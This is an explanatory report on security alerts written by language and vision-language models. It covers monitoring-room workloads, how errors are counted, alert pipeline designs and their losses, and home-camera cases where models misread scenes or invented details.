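# Security alerts written by large language models: errors, invented details and effects on operators

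## What a written security alert is, and how its errors are counted

A written security alert is a message in which a language model describes in ordinary words what a camera or sensor has picked up, such as "a person is trying a car door", along with a time and the name of the camera. A language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and then produces new text in response to its input. The message goes to an operator, meaning anyone who receives alerts and has to decide what to do about them, such as a guard in a control room, an agent who monitors other people's premises from a distant office, or a householder with a phone. Older alarm equipment gives operators a tone or a two-word label, and they have to look for themselves to find out what happened. A written alert describes the event, and operators may act on that description before they open the footage,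 or without opening it.

### The monitoring room

A monitoring room has far more cameras than people. *Behind the Camera* (Baillie, 2019) describes a council control room in northern England that started with 69 cameras in two towns and by 2019 had 128 in five, while also handling telecare alarms from elderly and disabled residents. By comparison, SNCF, the French national railway, has 11,000 cameras in Paris-region stations, and RATP, which runs much of the capital's public transport, has more than 14,000. Both figures come from the official evaluation of a camera-software trial at the 2024 Olympic Games, available from Vie publique, a French government information site.

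How many pictures one person can follow depends on the task. Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar (2012), in *Human Factors of CCTV*, reviewed about 40 publications and reported that most put the limit at 16 live images. Some of that research also suggested that an operator's chance of spotting an incident drops substantially above 100 cameras. Some control rooms have shown far more than 16 images. Gill and Spriggs (2005), who evaluated British camera schemes for the Home Office, found one room that showed 148 cameras on ten monitors. *Not the Usual Suspects* (2010), a field study of 13 control rooms and 38 operators published in *Security Journal*, also reported too many cameras and too few operators. These studies are old, and picture quality has improved a great deal since, but the number of cameras in Baillie's room nearly doubled over the same years.

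Very little happens on most of those screens. Gill and Spriggs's researchers spent 462.5 hours in 13 control rooms and logged an incident whenever an operator watched any target for a minute or more. Even with that broad definition, 48 hours of observation usually produced 20 or fewer incidents in the area under study, and in three residential areas it produced fewer than six. Only about a third of all incidents involved an identifiable offence. Fixed cameras showed the least activity, with 17 live sightings in three rooms over more than 108 hours. Operators passed on about a fifth of the incidents they watched, and those they did not pass on included one logged as "man wielding knife in bar".

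Operators in many monitoring rooms no longer have to watch screens constantly. Intersec (2020), a security trade magazine, described a remote monitoring centre where motion sensors and cameras on the customer's site raise an alarm when something moves in a chosen zone, and the alarm goes straight to the operator responsible for that site. This makes the work less boring, but most alarms concern nothing criminal. According to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*, the city's emergency centre took about 13,000 burglar-alarm calls from monitoring companies in 2023, and officers confirmed a crime, with an arrest or a written report, in fewer than 4% of them. An older guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing put the false share of US alarm calls at between 94 and 98 percent. US police answered some 36 million alarm activations in 2002. These burglar alarms involved no language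 model, but they are what operators were used to before written alerts.

### From a label to a sentence

Google made the case for written alerts in *Gemini for Home*, its launch text for a range of home products that includes cameras and doorbells. Google said owners had been getting a stream of notices such as "motion detected" and "person detected" and had to work out for themselves what mattered. The new system would instead tell them that "a USPS delivery driver is placing a package on the porch and walking away" (USPS is the United States Postal Service). Google's help page *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* gives simpler examples. "Activity or animal detected" becomes "dog barking and digging in garden", and a notice that first reads "Person seen" may change a little later to "Person rides bike outside".

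Written alerts are meant to let people watch less video. An owner who gets "motion detected" has to open the video to learn whether a parcel has come or a shadow has moved, and will probably stop opening it after a few dozen alerts caused by shadows. Google's help page tells subscribers that they don't need to tap every recorded event to find out what happened. In a control room, an operator with several alarms waiting could handle the one about a person on the fence before the one about a fox.

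Unlike a written alert, the alerts that SNCF's operators received during the Olympic trial came from software that writes no prose. The railway looked for four kinds of event: entry into a forbidden zone, crowd movement, crowd density and abandoned objects. Each alert gave only the camera, date, time and type of event. The system did not mark the object or person that had triggered it, as the Vie publique report explains, so the operator had to bring up the pictures, often from neighbouring cameras too, and work out what the cause was and whether it mattered. This made the process slow, and it meant that nobody could act on an alert without looking at the pictures.

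### What goes in and what comes out

Three kinds of program do the work behind these messages, and they differ in what they receive.

A detector is a conventional vision or sensor model that outputs labels and scores. Given an image, it might output "person, 0.6", often with a box around the relevant part of the image. Its makers fix the list of labels in advance, so a detector with labels for people, animals and vehicles cannot report a fire. The score measures how strongly the image matches the label, and whoever sets up the system chooses the score above which it sends a notice. Detectors make mistakes. Google's *Camera and doorbell alerts* warns that a T-shirt with a dog on it can trigger an animal notice and that the camera may mistake a person crawling on the ground for a pet.

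A text-only language model can write a security alert if something else supplies the facts. Given "person, 0.6, driveway, 02:14" and an instruction to inform the owner, it may return "A person is in your driveway at 2:14 a.m." The model has received no picture, so if the alert also mentions a hooded man, the hood came from the model's habits of phrasing, not from the input.

A vision-language model, or VLM, is a language model that also takes images or video frames as input. It can describe things for which nobody wrote a label, such as a ladder against a window. Its input is usually a clip, the short stretch of video on which one alert decision is made, and often includes only some of the clip's frames. *Large Language Models for Video Surveillance Applications* (De Silva, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple version for camera networks. The program cuts the video into still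 frames at a chosen rate and asks a VLM (Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, an early one) to describe each frame. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the descriptions are repetitive, and a second model condenses them into a summary that points the user to the parts worth watching. The second model receives only the descriptions, so it treats any mistake in them as fact.

### What a sentence claims

"Motion detected" contains one weak claim. If a branch moved, the alert was correct, though useless. Google's sentence about the delivery driver contains at least six claims: that a person was there, that the person works for the postal service, that the object is a package, that the person was putting it down, that this happened on the porch, and that the person then left. Any one of these could be wrong while the others are right. Some mistakes are harmless, such as naming the wrong courier firm, but confusing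 "placing" with "taking" is not. A still picture of someone bent over a parcel fits both words. Only the order of events distinguishes a delivery from a theft, and a model that receives a few frames has to infer that order from them.

Verbs can also imply intentions. "Is trying a car door" implies that the person wants to get in and perhaps has no right to, whereas the camera recorded a hand on a handle. "Loitering" and "casing" imply bad intent more strongly, and "waiting for a lift" implies an innocent purpose just as strongly. Google advertises its camera features as telling owners "what happened and why", but a camera cannot record why. Sometimes a person's purpose is plain from the pictures, and a good description should then include it. But inferred purposes and observed movements are written in the same grammar, so a reader without the video cannot tell which is which.

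Written alerts also tend to leave out doubt. A detector's score of 0.6 shows that the match was middling. The sentence "A person is in your driveway" omits that score, so unless the model adds a word like "possibly", the reader gets a flat assertion. People who write about camera footage often hedge. The notes from Gill and Spriggs's control rooms, for example, include "possible theft from shop" and "possible drug use". A language model can hedge too, but it may not do so in the cases that are uncertain.

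Errors in a written alert can affect what operators do next, because operators act on their understanding of the scene. CPNI's *Human factors in CCTV control rooms*, a British government guide, calls this understanding "situation awareness" and warns that losing it can rapidly lead to wrong assumptions and wrong actions. With a bare notice, operators have to work out what is happening from the pictures. A written alert already describes the scene, so if the description is mistaken, they start with a wrong understanding of it.

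### Four kinds of error

For example, a camera might watch a row of parked cars at night. If a stranger pulls at a door handle and the system sends no alert, it has missed the event. If a plastic bag blows past when nobody is there and the system tells the owner that a person is trying a car door, it has raised a false alarm, which is an alert for an event that did not happen.

A written alert can report a real event but get its details wrong, an error that a motion notice cannot contain. For example, the stranger pulls at the handle, and the alert describes a man in a red jacket with a crowbar, but the footage shows a woman in a dark coat with empty hands. The red jacket is a misreading of something in the picture. The crowbar is an invented detail, which means that nothing in the footage or sensor data supports it. Researchers usually call this a hallucination. An operator who sends a patrol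 to look for the red jacket may miss the right person, and the crowbar may change how the patrol approaches whoever it finds.

Finally, an alert's facts may all be right and its judgement of the threat wrong. For example, a person opens a car door at 2 a.m., takes out a bag and walks off. The alert overstates the threat if the person owns the car and it recommends calling the police, and understates the threat if the person is a thief and it labels the scene routine activity. More accurate recognition of the scene would not prevent either error, because the system has no information about who owns the car.

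Whether an alert is a false alarm or a wrong judgement depends on how one defines an event. Seattle Police Department attributes most of its 13,000 calls to a homeowner or employee who tripped a sensor. If "event" means a person entering, those alarms accurately detected harmless people, and they were false alarms only if it means a burglary. The city's law is closer to the second definition. It treats a call as false unless someone finds evidence of a crime or confirms a need for police, and also when the monitoring company cancels the dispatch. An alarm that scared off a burglar who left no trace would therefore count as false. Official counts of false alarms are thus probably somewhat higher than the number of alarms with no real cause, and anyone comparing error rates from different sources has to check how each one defined a real event.

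### Recall, precision and the base rate

Once "event" is defined, missed events and false alarms can be shown in a small table. The numbers below are made up, for a system that processes 10,000 clips, 100 of which contain a real event. Each event is confined to a single clip.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real event in the clip | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No event in the clip | 320 | 9,580 | 9,900 |
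| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all clips that contain a real event, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of real events that produce an alert, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real events, 80 out of 400, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of event-free clips that produce an alert, 320 out of 9,900, or about 3.2%.

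The false-positive rate is easily confused with the share of alerts that are false. In the table, the same 320 mistakes produce a false-positive rate of 3.2% and make up 80% of all alerts, so a vendor who quotes the first figure and an operator who complains about the second may both be right. The figures differ because the base rate is low, and when real events are rare, even a low false-positive rate leaves precision poor. Plain accuracy, the share of all clips that the system handles correctly, is misleading here because a system that never sent an alert would score 99%, while the system in the table scores 96.6%.

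Which of these figures can be calculated depends on what was counted. Seattle's "less than 4%" is a precision, the share of alarm calls that turned out to involve a crime. Calculating recall would also require a count of the burglaries in which the alarm stayed silent, and calculating a false-positive rate would require a record of the hours with no crime and no alarm.

The table does not record wrong details. Suppose that 12 of the 80 correct alerts describe the wrong action or report a weapon in a hand that is empty. Recall is still 80% and precision still 20%, the same as if every description were true. Someone has to compare the text with the footage and count these errors separately, and the result depends on the unit counted. An alert with six claims, one of them false, counts as wrong if the unit is the alert, but as five-sixths right if the unit is the claim. Judgements of threat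 are harder to count because the footage may not show whether they are right. The count then depends on human reviewers' judgements of the scene, and reviewers can disagree.

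## How a camera or sensor signal becomes an alert

A system that writes security alerts has to pick out the moments that deserve an alert and describe them in words. In the simplest design, a detector and a few fixed rules pick the moments, and a language model that receives only text writes the alert. In a second design, a vision-language model (VLM) receives video frames and does both jobs. A detector-first pipeline continuously runs a detector that needs little computation, and calls a VLM only when the detector finds something, to confirm, reject or describe it. Every step in these designs discards information that is then unavailable to later steps.

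### From labels to a sentence

*On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (Schappacher-Tilp, Kaehling and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which the language model receives only text. The researchers built it at FH Joanneum, a university of applied sciences in Graz, from a Raspberry Pi 5 (a cheap single-board computer), a camera and an add-on chip that speeds up image recognition. To protect privacy, the prototype deletes each picture as soon as the detector has processed it, and only the finished alert leaves the device. The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, requires camera owners to collect no more personal data than they need.

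The camera supplies frames of 2028 by 1520 pixels. The software crops each frame to its centre and shrinks it to 640 by 640, the size the detector accepts. Even if the crop keeps the full height, it removes a quarter of the width, so a person at the edge of the view may be cut out. The detector, YOLOv5n-seg, is a small model that recognises 80 kinds of everyday object, including people, cars and backpacks but not ladders, crowbars or guns. The prototype accepts any detection with a score above 0.25. After this step, the system has no record of what a person looks like or is doing.

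Trigger rules then compare the labels in each frame with those in the previous frame. The rules recognise five events: a person enters an empty scene, the last person leaves, the number of people changes, another kind of object appears, or such an object disappears. After an event triggers, it cannot trigger again with the same label for five seconds, which stops a flickering detection from producing a stream of alerts.

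These rules miss a lot. A second car that parks beside the first triggers nothing, because "car" was already on the list. If one person walks out of view in the same frame in which another walks in, the count stays the same and nothing triggers. A man who climbs through a window produces the same two events as a man who crosses the lawn, a person entering and a person leaving.

For each event, the program writes a short record in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. In the paper's example, the record holds a time (15:02:14 on 20 May 2026), an event type ("person_entered"), a label ("person") and a detail ("1 person(s) entered the frame"). It leaves out the detector's score and the person's position in the picture. Without the position, the language model cannot distinguish a person at the gate from one at the back door.

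The record and four rules go to Phi-3 Mini, a language model small enough to run on the same board. The model should describe only what the JSON states. It should not infer intent, emotion or any further behaviour. It should never mention pixels, coordinates, boxes or image content. If nothing requires the operator's attention, it should reply with exactly "No alert."

For the example above, a typical result is "One individual has entered the monitored area." The record already contained nearly the same sentence, so the language model may add little. A fixed template could produce all five sample alerts in the paper by Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues almost instantly, with no risk of invented details. They themselves recommend templates where an alert has to arrive within a second.

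The five samples, one for each event type, stay within the facts supplied, and the team takes this as confirmation that the rules work. However, the team did not measure an error rate, and five chosen examples cannot establish one. The team also concedes that the model occasionally adds plausible details that the record does not support, though how often is unknown.

### Late, dropped and suppressed alerts

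Detection takes 65 milliseconds per frame according to the paper's table of timings, and 85 to 150 according to its text. Either is fast enough to detect a person on foot. Writing the alert takes about 43 seconds. The detector keeps running meanwhile, but the alert may be out of date when somebody reads it. One sample alert reads "The monitored area is now unoccupied," but the person may have come back before this text appears. None of the five samples gives the time of the event, although the record includes it.

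New events wait in a queue with room for two. When the queue is full, the program drops further events without notifying anyone. If an event happens every 10 seconds and the model needs 43 seconds to write each alert, it can report only 10 of every 43 events, and the other 77% or so go unreported. An event that takes the last free place in the queue waits for the alert in progress and for the event ahead of it, so its alert appears about two minutes after it happened.

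A real yard may produce no events for hours and then six within a minute, perhaps because several people have climbed the fence. The queue keeps the oldest events and drops the newest, so an operator might read that one person has entered but not that two more followed or that a suitcase disappeared.

The size of the losses depends on the 43-second delay, and the paper is somewhat inconsistent about that figure. It also reports that loading the model in advance brings later queries below 5 seconds, which is fast enough to handle one event every 10 seconds without losses. The 43 seconds is the better guide because it is the average the team measured in sustained operation. A faster computer would shorten the delay, but any system that writes alerts more slowly than events arrive needs a rule for what to drop.

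An event can also be lost when the model replies "No alert." The fourth rule requires the model to judge whether anything needs attention, but the prompt gives no standard for this, and the second rule forbids guesses about intent. The model has only a label, an event type and a time to work from. The program discards a "No alert." reply without logging it, so the alert log looks the same whether the model dismissed an event, the queue dropped it, or nothing happened. Nobody can check the footage afterwards, because the prototype has deleted it. The prototype's screen does list trigger events as they fire, and saving that list would at least let an operator count how many never became alerts.

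### Door records and sounds

The language model in this design receives only text, so the text doesn't have to come from a camera. A door-access system logs which card opened which door, and a sound classifier outputs labels such as "glass breaking, 0.7". Either can fill the same kind of record.

Suppose an access log shows that the reader at door 3 refused card 5512 at 02:14:07, and that door 3 reported "forced open" at 02:14:31. A language model might turn these two entries into "Someone with an invalid card forced open door 3 at 2:14 a.m.", but the log does not establish that one person did both things. Access systems usually report "forced open" when a door opens without a valid card or a press of the exit button, so an employee who leaves through a door with a faulty exit sensor can produce the same entry. The log also does not identify who was holding card 5512.

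Access logs and sound detectors lose different information than cameras do. An access log records the exact door and second, with no picture to misread, but it omits anyone who follows a colleague through on one card. A sound label leaves out where the sound came from and what else was audible. Breaking glass could be a window or a dropped bottle, and a text-only model that receives just the label has to guess which.

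### A VLM that receives sampled frames

A VLM can report things for which the Graz prototype has no label, such as a ladder or a struggle, but it is much slower than a detector and needs far more memory. *Cerberus* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) timed several models on the same graphics card. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small VLM from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 8.48 seconds to process ten frames. YOLOv10-L, a detector, took 0.43 seconds and used a twentieth of the memory. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces ten frames in 0.4 seconds, so a system that uses a VLM like this one has to skip most of the video.

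The usual solution is to sample frames at a fixed rate, often one per second. Anything that happens between two samples is lost. At one frame per second, an action that lasts 0.4 seconds, such as a hand lifting a phone from a table, has a 40% chance of appearing in a sampled frame. Longer actions appear only as separate stills. If the program sends these to the model one at a time, their order is also lost, and the model can't distinguish leaving a parcel from taking one.

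A VLM can also miss information in a frame that it does receive. Zheng and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a vehicle in a street scene was breaking the traffic rules. The model focused on a large car in the foreground and a stop sign, and missed a white car in the distance driving the wrong way.

*VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) tested single-frame questioning on a large scale. The system sends a VLM one frame per second with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the frame shows fighting. It saves the frames that get a confident "yes", with their times, for a person to review. The operator sees the frame itself instead of a written description, so a wrong answer is easy to catch.

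The team tested four VLMs of about 7 billion parameters on 950 videos of real crimes and accidents, almost 34 hours in all, and asked each question in three wordings. Team members also marked by hand whether the crime was recognisable in each of 5,909 frames from 65 of the videos. To measure false alarms, they asked the models the questions for all 13 categories about 50 normal videos and counted every "yes" as a false alarm.

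| Model | "Yes" when the crime was visible | "Yes" when it was not (crime videos) | "Yes" in normal videos | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 0.07% | 145 ms |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 1.4% | 350 ms |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 17% | 260 ms |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 42% | 90 ms |

InstructBLIP missed very little because it answered yes nearly every time. Qwen2.5-VL was far more selective. It flagged no frames in about a third of the crime videos, and it flagged at least one frame in only 23% of the shooting videos. Cavasin and colleagues rank Qwen2.5-VL first on a score they devised, which penalises frequent yes answers. An operator who worried more about missed robberies than about unnecessary checks might prefer another model.

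As the second and third columns of figures show, Qwen2.5-VL gave a wrong "yes" on 6% of the frames from crime videos but on only 0.07% of the frames from normal ones. Part of the reason is probably that the question asked about each crime video matched its content. A shop counter a minute before a robbery looks more like a robbery than an empty corridor does. Even at a rate of 0.07%, a camera sampled once a second, or 86,400 times a day, would produce about 60 false flags a day for each question asked.

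The wording of the question also affected the answers. When asked instead whether a frame showed "something that could be interpreted as" the crime, LLaVA-1.5 answered "uncertain" for 80% of the hand-checked frames. VESSI treats an "uncertain" answer as no alert.

The paper claims that the best model cut review time by more than 85%, based on comparing the computer's processing time with the length of the video. No operators took part, and the figure excludes the time a person would need to look through the flagged frames. The processing time is also for a single question. If a live system asked about all 13 categories one after another, Qwen2.5-VL would need almost two seconds for each frame, and one graphics card could not keep up with one camera.

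All four models date from 2023 to early 2025. Newer ones may well do better, but judging one frame at a time would still limit them. In the study, flags switched on and off between neighbouring frames of the same event, as expected when a system judges each frame without reference to the last.

### Calling the VLM only when something happens

Most footage shows nothing of interest, so it makes sense to screen it first with a method that needs less computation than a VLM. NVIDIA's *How Vision AI Agents Reduce False Positive Alerts in Smart City Monitoring* (2026) describes using the customer's existing system for this. That system raises an alert when somebody crosses a line or a detector finds an object. The software then asks a VLM, in words the customer has chosen, whether the event meets the criteria for a real incident, and operators receive only the alerts that pass. The rule for calling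 the VLM is very simple, and a city can keep its cameras and detectors. But NVIDIA gives no figures for speed, or for the shares of false alarms and real incidents that the check removes. It also suggests that the model can determine "the true intent of the action", which a camera can't record.

Zheng and colleagues' system, Cerberus, has a more elaborate rule for when to call the VLM. Before the system goes live, a VLM describes normal footage from the camera, and a language model condenses the descriptions into general rules about what is normal there. Once the system is running, each frame has to pass two filters to reach the VLM. One discards the frame if almost nothing has moved since the previous one. On two campus datasets, this filter kept more than 99.8% of the abnormal frames, but it would tend to discard frames in which a collapsed person lies still in an otherwise empty corridor.

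The other filter uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a sentence. It compares the frame with the rules for normal behaviour and with 339 general descriptions of actions, and keeps the five best matches. It then adds the scores of the matching rules and subtracts the scores of the matching actions. With made-up numbers, if two rules match at 0.30 and 0.28 and three actions at 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25, the total is 0.58 minus 0.78, or −0.20. If the total is below a set threshold, the filter sends the frame to the VLM.

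The VLM then writes a description of the frame, on which red circles or squares mark what is moving. Another model compares this description with the same rules and actions to classify the frame as normal or abnormal. This last step uses only text, so the system misses anything unusual that the description leaves out.

When 1% of frames were abnormal, Cerberus processed about 58 frames a second on one graphics card, compared with 0.38 for the most accurate competing system. On the original test videos, where between 17% and 75% of frames are abnormal, Cerberus slowed to under 5 frames a second because far more frames reached the VLM. The team created the 1% condition by duplicating normal frames, so the added footage contained no new kinds of harmless activity. New kinds would keep appearing on a real street, so the system would probably run somewhat slower there.

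The paper's headline accuracy of 97.2% is Cerberus's AUC divided by that of the competing system. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher abnormality score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random scoring would give 50%. Cerberus's actual AUC was about 83% on one campus dataset (ShanghaiTech) and 74% on the other (NWPU Campus). At the threshold the team used, it caught 48% and 41% of the abnormal frames, respectively. The CLIP filter is meant to let through more than 95% of them, so most of the loss must come later, when the system works from the description. But an incident lasts for many frames, and a system that misses half of them may still catch the incident.

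Precision was 89% and 68%, but again on videos full of abnormal events. The ShanghaiTech figures imply that about 4% of normal frames were wrongly flagged. If that rate held on footage with 1% abnormal frames, only about one in ten flagged frames would actually be abnormal. The NWPU Campus figures give almost the same result. The paper's high speed and high precision therefore apply under different conditions, and a buyer should not expect both at once.

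*MoG-VLM* (Dawoud, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) sends a vision-language model (VLM) at least one frame per second, and more when there is unusual motion. If the picture is changing by more than 2.3 standard deviations above that camera's running average, the program samples three frames per second for about a second before and after. A language model reads the VLM's description of each frame and scores it from 0 (normal) to 1 (highly abnormal). If a score is above 0.5, the program goes back through the preceding frames at full rate, first 5 of them, then 10 more and then 15 more, stopping early if the scores fall. A second VLM describes sequences of ten frames, which recovers some of the order of events that single frames lose, and the program combines the frame and sequence scores.

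MoG-VLM reached an AUC of 92% on XD-Violence, a large collection of violent scenes, 88% on MSAD, 84% on UCF-Crime (the source of VESSI's crime videos) and 79% on ShanghaiTech. It processes around 40 frames a second on one graphics card, counting the frames it skips. Timings by Dawoud and colleagues suggest that the motion rule takes 6% to 17% longer than plain sampling at one frame a second, although they credit it with part of the system's speed. The rule raises AUC by 0.7 to 3.3 points.

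Motion was a poor indicator of inconspicuous offences. The AUC was only 60% for shoplifting, against 95% for assault. In one campus video, the rule missed a skater among pedestrians, whose movement looked much like walking. In a road-accident video, the system missed the brief impact but gave high scores to the aftermath, when the victim was on the ground. An operator would have received a late alert that could not have described how the victim came to be lying there.

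A system that processes forty frames a second can still take many seconds to produce an alert. MoG-VLM's main VLM handles frames in batches of 24, and each batch takes about 8 seconds. A single live camera sampled once a second would need 24 seconds to fill a batch. Smaller batches would shorten the wait but somewhat reduce throughput. These tests used recorded video, so all the frames were available from the start.

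### Whether the VLM should have a say in detection

In NVIDIA's arrangement and in Cerberus, the VLM can stop an alert. *Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring* (Asres, Jiao and Omlin, 2026) argues for keeping detection and explanation separate. Its system, XAVAD, covers every person in the video with a solid mask and passes the masked video to a lightweight detector. A VLM receives frames only when the detector raises an alert, and then writes a description of what seems to be wrong.

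There are two reasons to run a vision-language model (VLM) only after an alert has been raised. First, abnormal events are rare and VLMs are expensive, so running one on every stream wastes money and memory. Second, VLMs are trained mostly on huge amounts of unchecked internet material and pick up its prejudices, which can affect who gets reported if the model decides what counts as abnormal. Using the model only after the alert keeps those prejudices from causing the alert, though they can still distort the description.

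The argument is sound, but separation does not make the detector fair. Detectors trained on unbalanced footage can also treat groups of people differently, as Asres and colleagues acknowledge, which is one reason for the masks. Separation also gives up the benefit that NVIDIA advertises, because if the VLM can only describe alerts, every false alarm from the detector still reaches the operator, now with an explanation. Letting the VLM cancel alerts has its own risk, since some of its mistakes become missed events that no operator hears about. XAVAD offers a possible compromise. Its VLM also reports whether it finds anything abnormal and of what type, and the team suggests comparing this with the detector's result. If the two disagree, a system could still send the alert and mention the disagreement.

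The masks that hide faces, skin and clothing can also hide a gun held close to the body. In tests on AI-generated camera images, ordinary masks lowered the system's score for locating guns by 44% and for locating knives by 36%. A masking method that leaves guns, knives and bags uncovered reduced these losses to 24% for guns and 1% for knives. Guns remained difficult, probably because people hold them closer to the body and because a dark gun barely stands out against a black mask.

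## Invented and mistaken details in descriptions

A vision-language model (VLM) that writes only after a detector has raised an alert, as in XAVAD, can still describe the scene wrongly. It may misidentify something in the image, guess at an action from a few frames, or add a detail that is common in similar scenes but absent from this one. A summary built from earlier descriptions can repeat their mistakes and add new ones.

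Most public examples come from home cameras, because householders know their own homes and can quickly recognise an absurd alert. Their reports are evidence that errors occur, but hardly any include a count of correct alerts, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. The camera makers don't explain individual cases in their replies, so the causes suggested below are inferences from the alert and the footage.

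### Misread pixels

Kristi Buckley of Houston was at work when her Wyze camera sent an alert that her neighbour's house was on fire. The video showed the brake lights of the neighbour's car in the dark. The false fire alert has since recurred, and a long reflection in her window triggered the alert "Tornado sighted." Her story appears in *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. In the same report, a Ring camera on Long Island described a fat raccoon as "a dark-colored bear", and a Blink camera in Florida reported a teenager's reflection in a glass door as somebody outside.

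These pictures are ambiguous. A raccoon near the lens can fill as much of the frame as a bear farther off, and one camera cannot easily measure distance. A red glow on a dark street has much the same colour as fire, and a single frame does not show whether it flickers. People resolve such doubts with what they know about the place, such as how wide the path is or where the neighbour parks.

The design of VLMs helps explain why their descriptions sound so sure. An encoder turns the frames into numbers, and a language model turns those numbers into text. *VistaDPO* (2025), a paper on training video models, argues that the language model writes overconfident text even when the encoder has misread the scene, because the language model has learned from far more data than the encoder.

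Google's cameras made a similar mistake in the home of Ryan Whitwam, a reviewer for Ars Technica. His first daily summary included a sentence that became the title of his article, *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room* (Whitwam, 2025). The deer was one of his dogs. A model guessing from what is usually in a family room would more likely have written "dog", so this one probably misread the picture. The system reported the deer even though it described the event as unexpected, whereas a person would have looked again.

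Google told Whitwam that accuracy depends partly on how much visual detail a clip contains, and that a large language model sometimes makes "inferential mistakes". Wyze's co-founder Dave Crosby told the Wall Street Journal that the descriptions are usually accurate and improving with users' responses, but that the models still have billions of unique scenarios to learn. A Ring spokesman said that descriptions may occasionally be imprecise and that the company uses customers' input to refine its model. None of these replies included an error rate.

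The companies may be right that such errors are rare. If one maker's customers received a million written alerts a day and one in 10,000 was badly wrong, they would still get 100 bad alerts a day, enough for a newspaper article.

### Actions guessed from a few frames

Actions are harder to describe correctly than objects because an action takes time and the model may receive only a few moments of it. The reviewer in *Gemini in Google Home Keeps Mistaking My Dog for a Cat* found "Person walks by" useful for dismissing alerts about passers-by, but sometimes the alert read "Person walks up stairs" when people had only walked along the pavement. A still image of someone mid-stride beside the steps would fit either description.

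Vanessa Soderstrom, a Blink owner in Florida, received the alert "a person is jumping from the roof of a house" after she stood up quickly on her screened porch and grabbed a hose or a broom. A crouched figure in one frame and an upright one in the next could suggest a jump, but she also thought the porch screen might have warped the picture.

For *I let Gemini watch my family for the weekend*, an article in The Verge, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy filled her house with Google cameras for three days. She reports that when a package was on her doorstep waiting for collection, the alerts described anyone who approached the door as delivering it. A daily summary also recorded the delivery of a pizza oven that she was taking away. The first and last frames of a clip would often settle such cases, since a visitor cannot have brought a package that was there before they arrived. But a model may not compare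 the two frames, even if it receives both in order.

According to *Glance, Scrutinize, and Think* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, most systems of this kind process the whole video, or evenly spaced frames from it, in one pass. They cannot return to a doubtful moment, as a guard can by replaying the clip. MoG-VLM is a partial exception because it goes back through earlier frames, but it does so in response to a high score rather than to doubt about what somebody did.

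### Details supplied by habit

A language model learns which words tend to occur together, and a VLM also learns which words tend to accompany which pictures. These associations usually help. For example, a person in uniform who carries a box from a van to a porch is almost certainly making a delivery, even if no frame shows the box on the ground. But the associations can cause mistakes when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar situation.

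Whitwam found that the alerts described anyone holding anything in his back garden as doing yardwork. When Tuohy's husband left the house with a shotgun, the alert described the gun as a garden tool. Tuohy also brandished a large knife at the camera, and the alerts used words such as "chopping" and "carving" but did not mention a knife. A model biased towards common scenes would produce both results, because people in gardens usually carry tools and people with knives in kitchens are usually cooking. But Google may also have told the model to avoid naming weapons. Tuohy could not tell which explanation was right and had asked the company.

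An Australian user's Google cameras kept reporting cats as raccoons, although Australia has no wild raccoons and the user had set the location correctly. The cameras also labelled some kangaroos and wallabies as people. Android Authority's *Gemini's camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* suggests that the training data may not have been international enough. That seems plausible, since small animals in American gardens at night are often raccoons.

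In *Do LVLMs Truly Understand Video Anomalies?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed how often particular objects in VLMs' training images appear with particular phrases in the accompanying text. They then ran experiments under different data settings and found that the models tended to rely on these patterns when making judgements. If an object often appeared with phrases about normal events, or about abnormal ones, the model applied that association to scenes where it did not belong and misjudged them.

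If most fire engines in a model's training data came with text about emergencies, the model might report an emergency when an engine is parked at a school fair. If most knives came with text about cooking, it might describe a stranger holding a knife in a hallway as someone preparing food. Such a model would be right most of the time, because most fire engines and knives in new footage would fit the pattern too. Its errors would occur mainly in the unusual scenes that a security system is meant to report.

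Habit can therefore make a scene sound either worse or more innocent than it was. In tests on surveillance videos, *FineVAU* (Pereira, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) found that models often described abnormal events as normal ones, for example a fight as a conversation, and less often invented an abnormal event in a normal scene. Press reports of nonexistent burglars and bears suggest the opposite, but they depend on what householders notice. An owner will check the video after reading that there is a stranger in the living room, but probably not after reading that someone is gardening, so a mistake that makes a scene sound innocent may go unnoticed.

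### Errors that grow in summaries

Google's Home Brief is a daily summary of what the cameras recorded. Gemini, Google's language model, receives only the clips that contain events, without sound, and describes each one. Whitwam explains that the system condenses these descriptions into the brief at the end of the day. Any mistake in a clip's description can reach the summary, as in the two-model program by De Silva and colleagues.

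A summary can also be wrong when the individual descriptions are right. Over her three days, Tuohy noticed only two major errors in the individual alerts, the imaginary deliveries and a dog reported as a fox, but she judged the daily summaries to be only about 80% correct. The Halloween summary described her and her daughter enjoying the evening with the trick-or-treaters, but her daughter was not at home. Another had Tuohy and her husband relaxing on the couch "along with others" when they were alone. A list of separate sightings contains little information about who was together or what mood they were in, and a model asked for a readable account of the day may fill in both. The 80% figure is one reviewer's estimate for one household, but it is one of the few figures in these reports.

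*People think Google Home's latest feature might be in need of an exorcism* (Android Authority, 2025) reports that one user's brief described somebody who walked into the living room, sat on a recliner and returned later in the evening. The user said that nobody had been home for 24 hours. The article also quotes a user whose indoor cameras reported the lights of passing cars as a person moving about the room. The first user's cameras may have made a similar mistake in two clips recorded a few hours apart, which the summary then combined into one visitor who came back. Even if both clips had shown a real person, "returned" would have added the claim that it was the same person each time.

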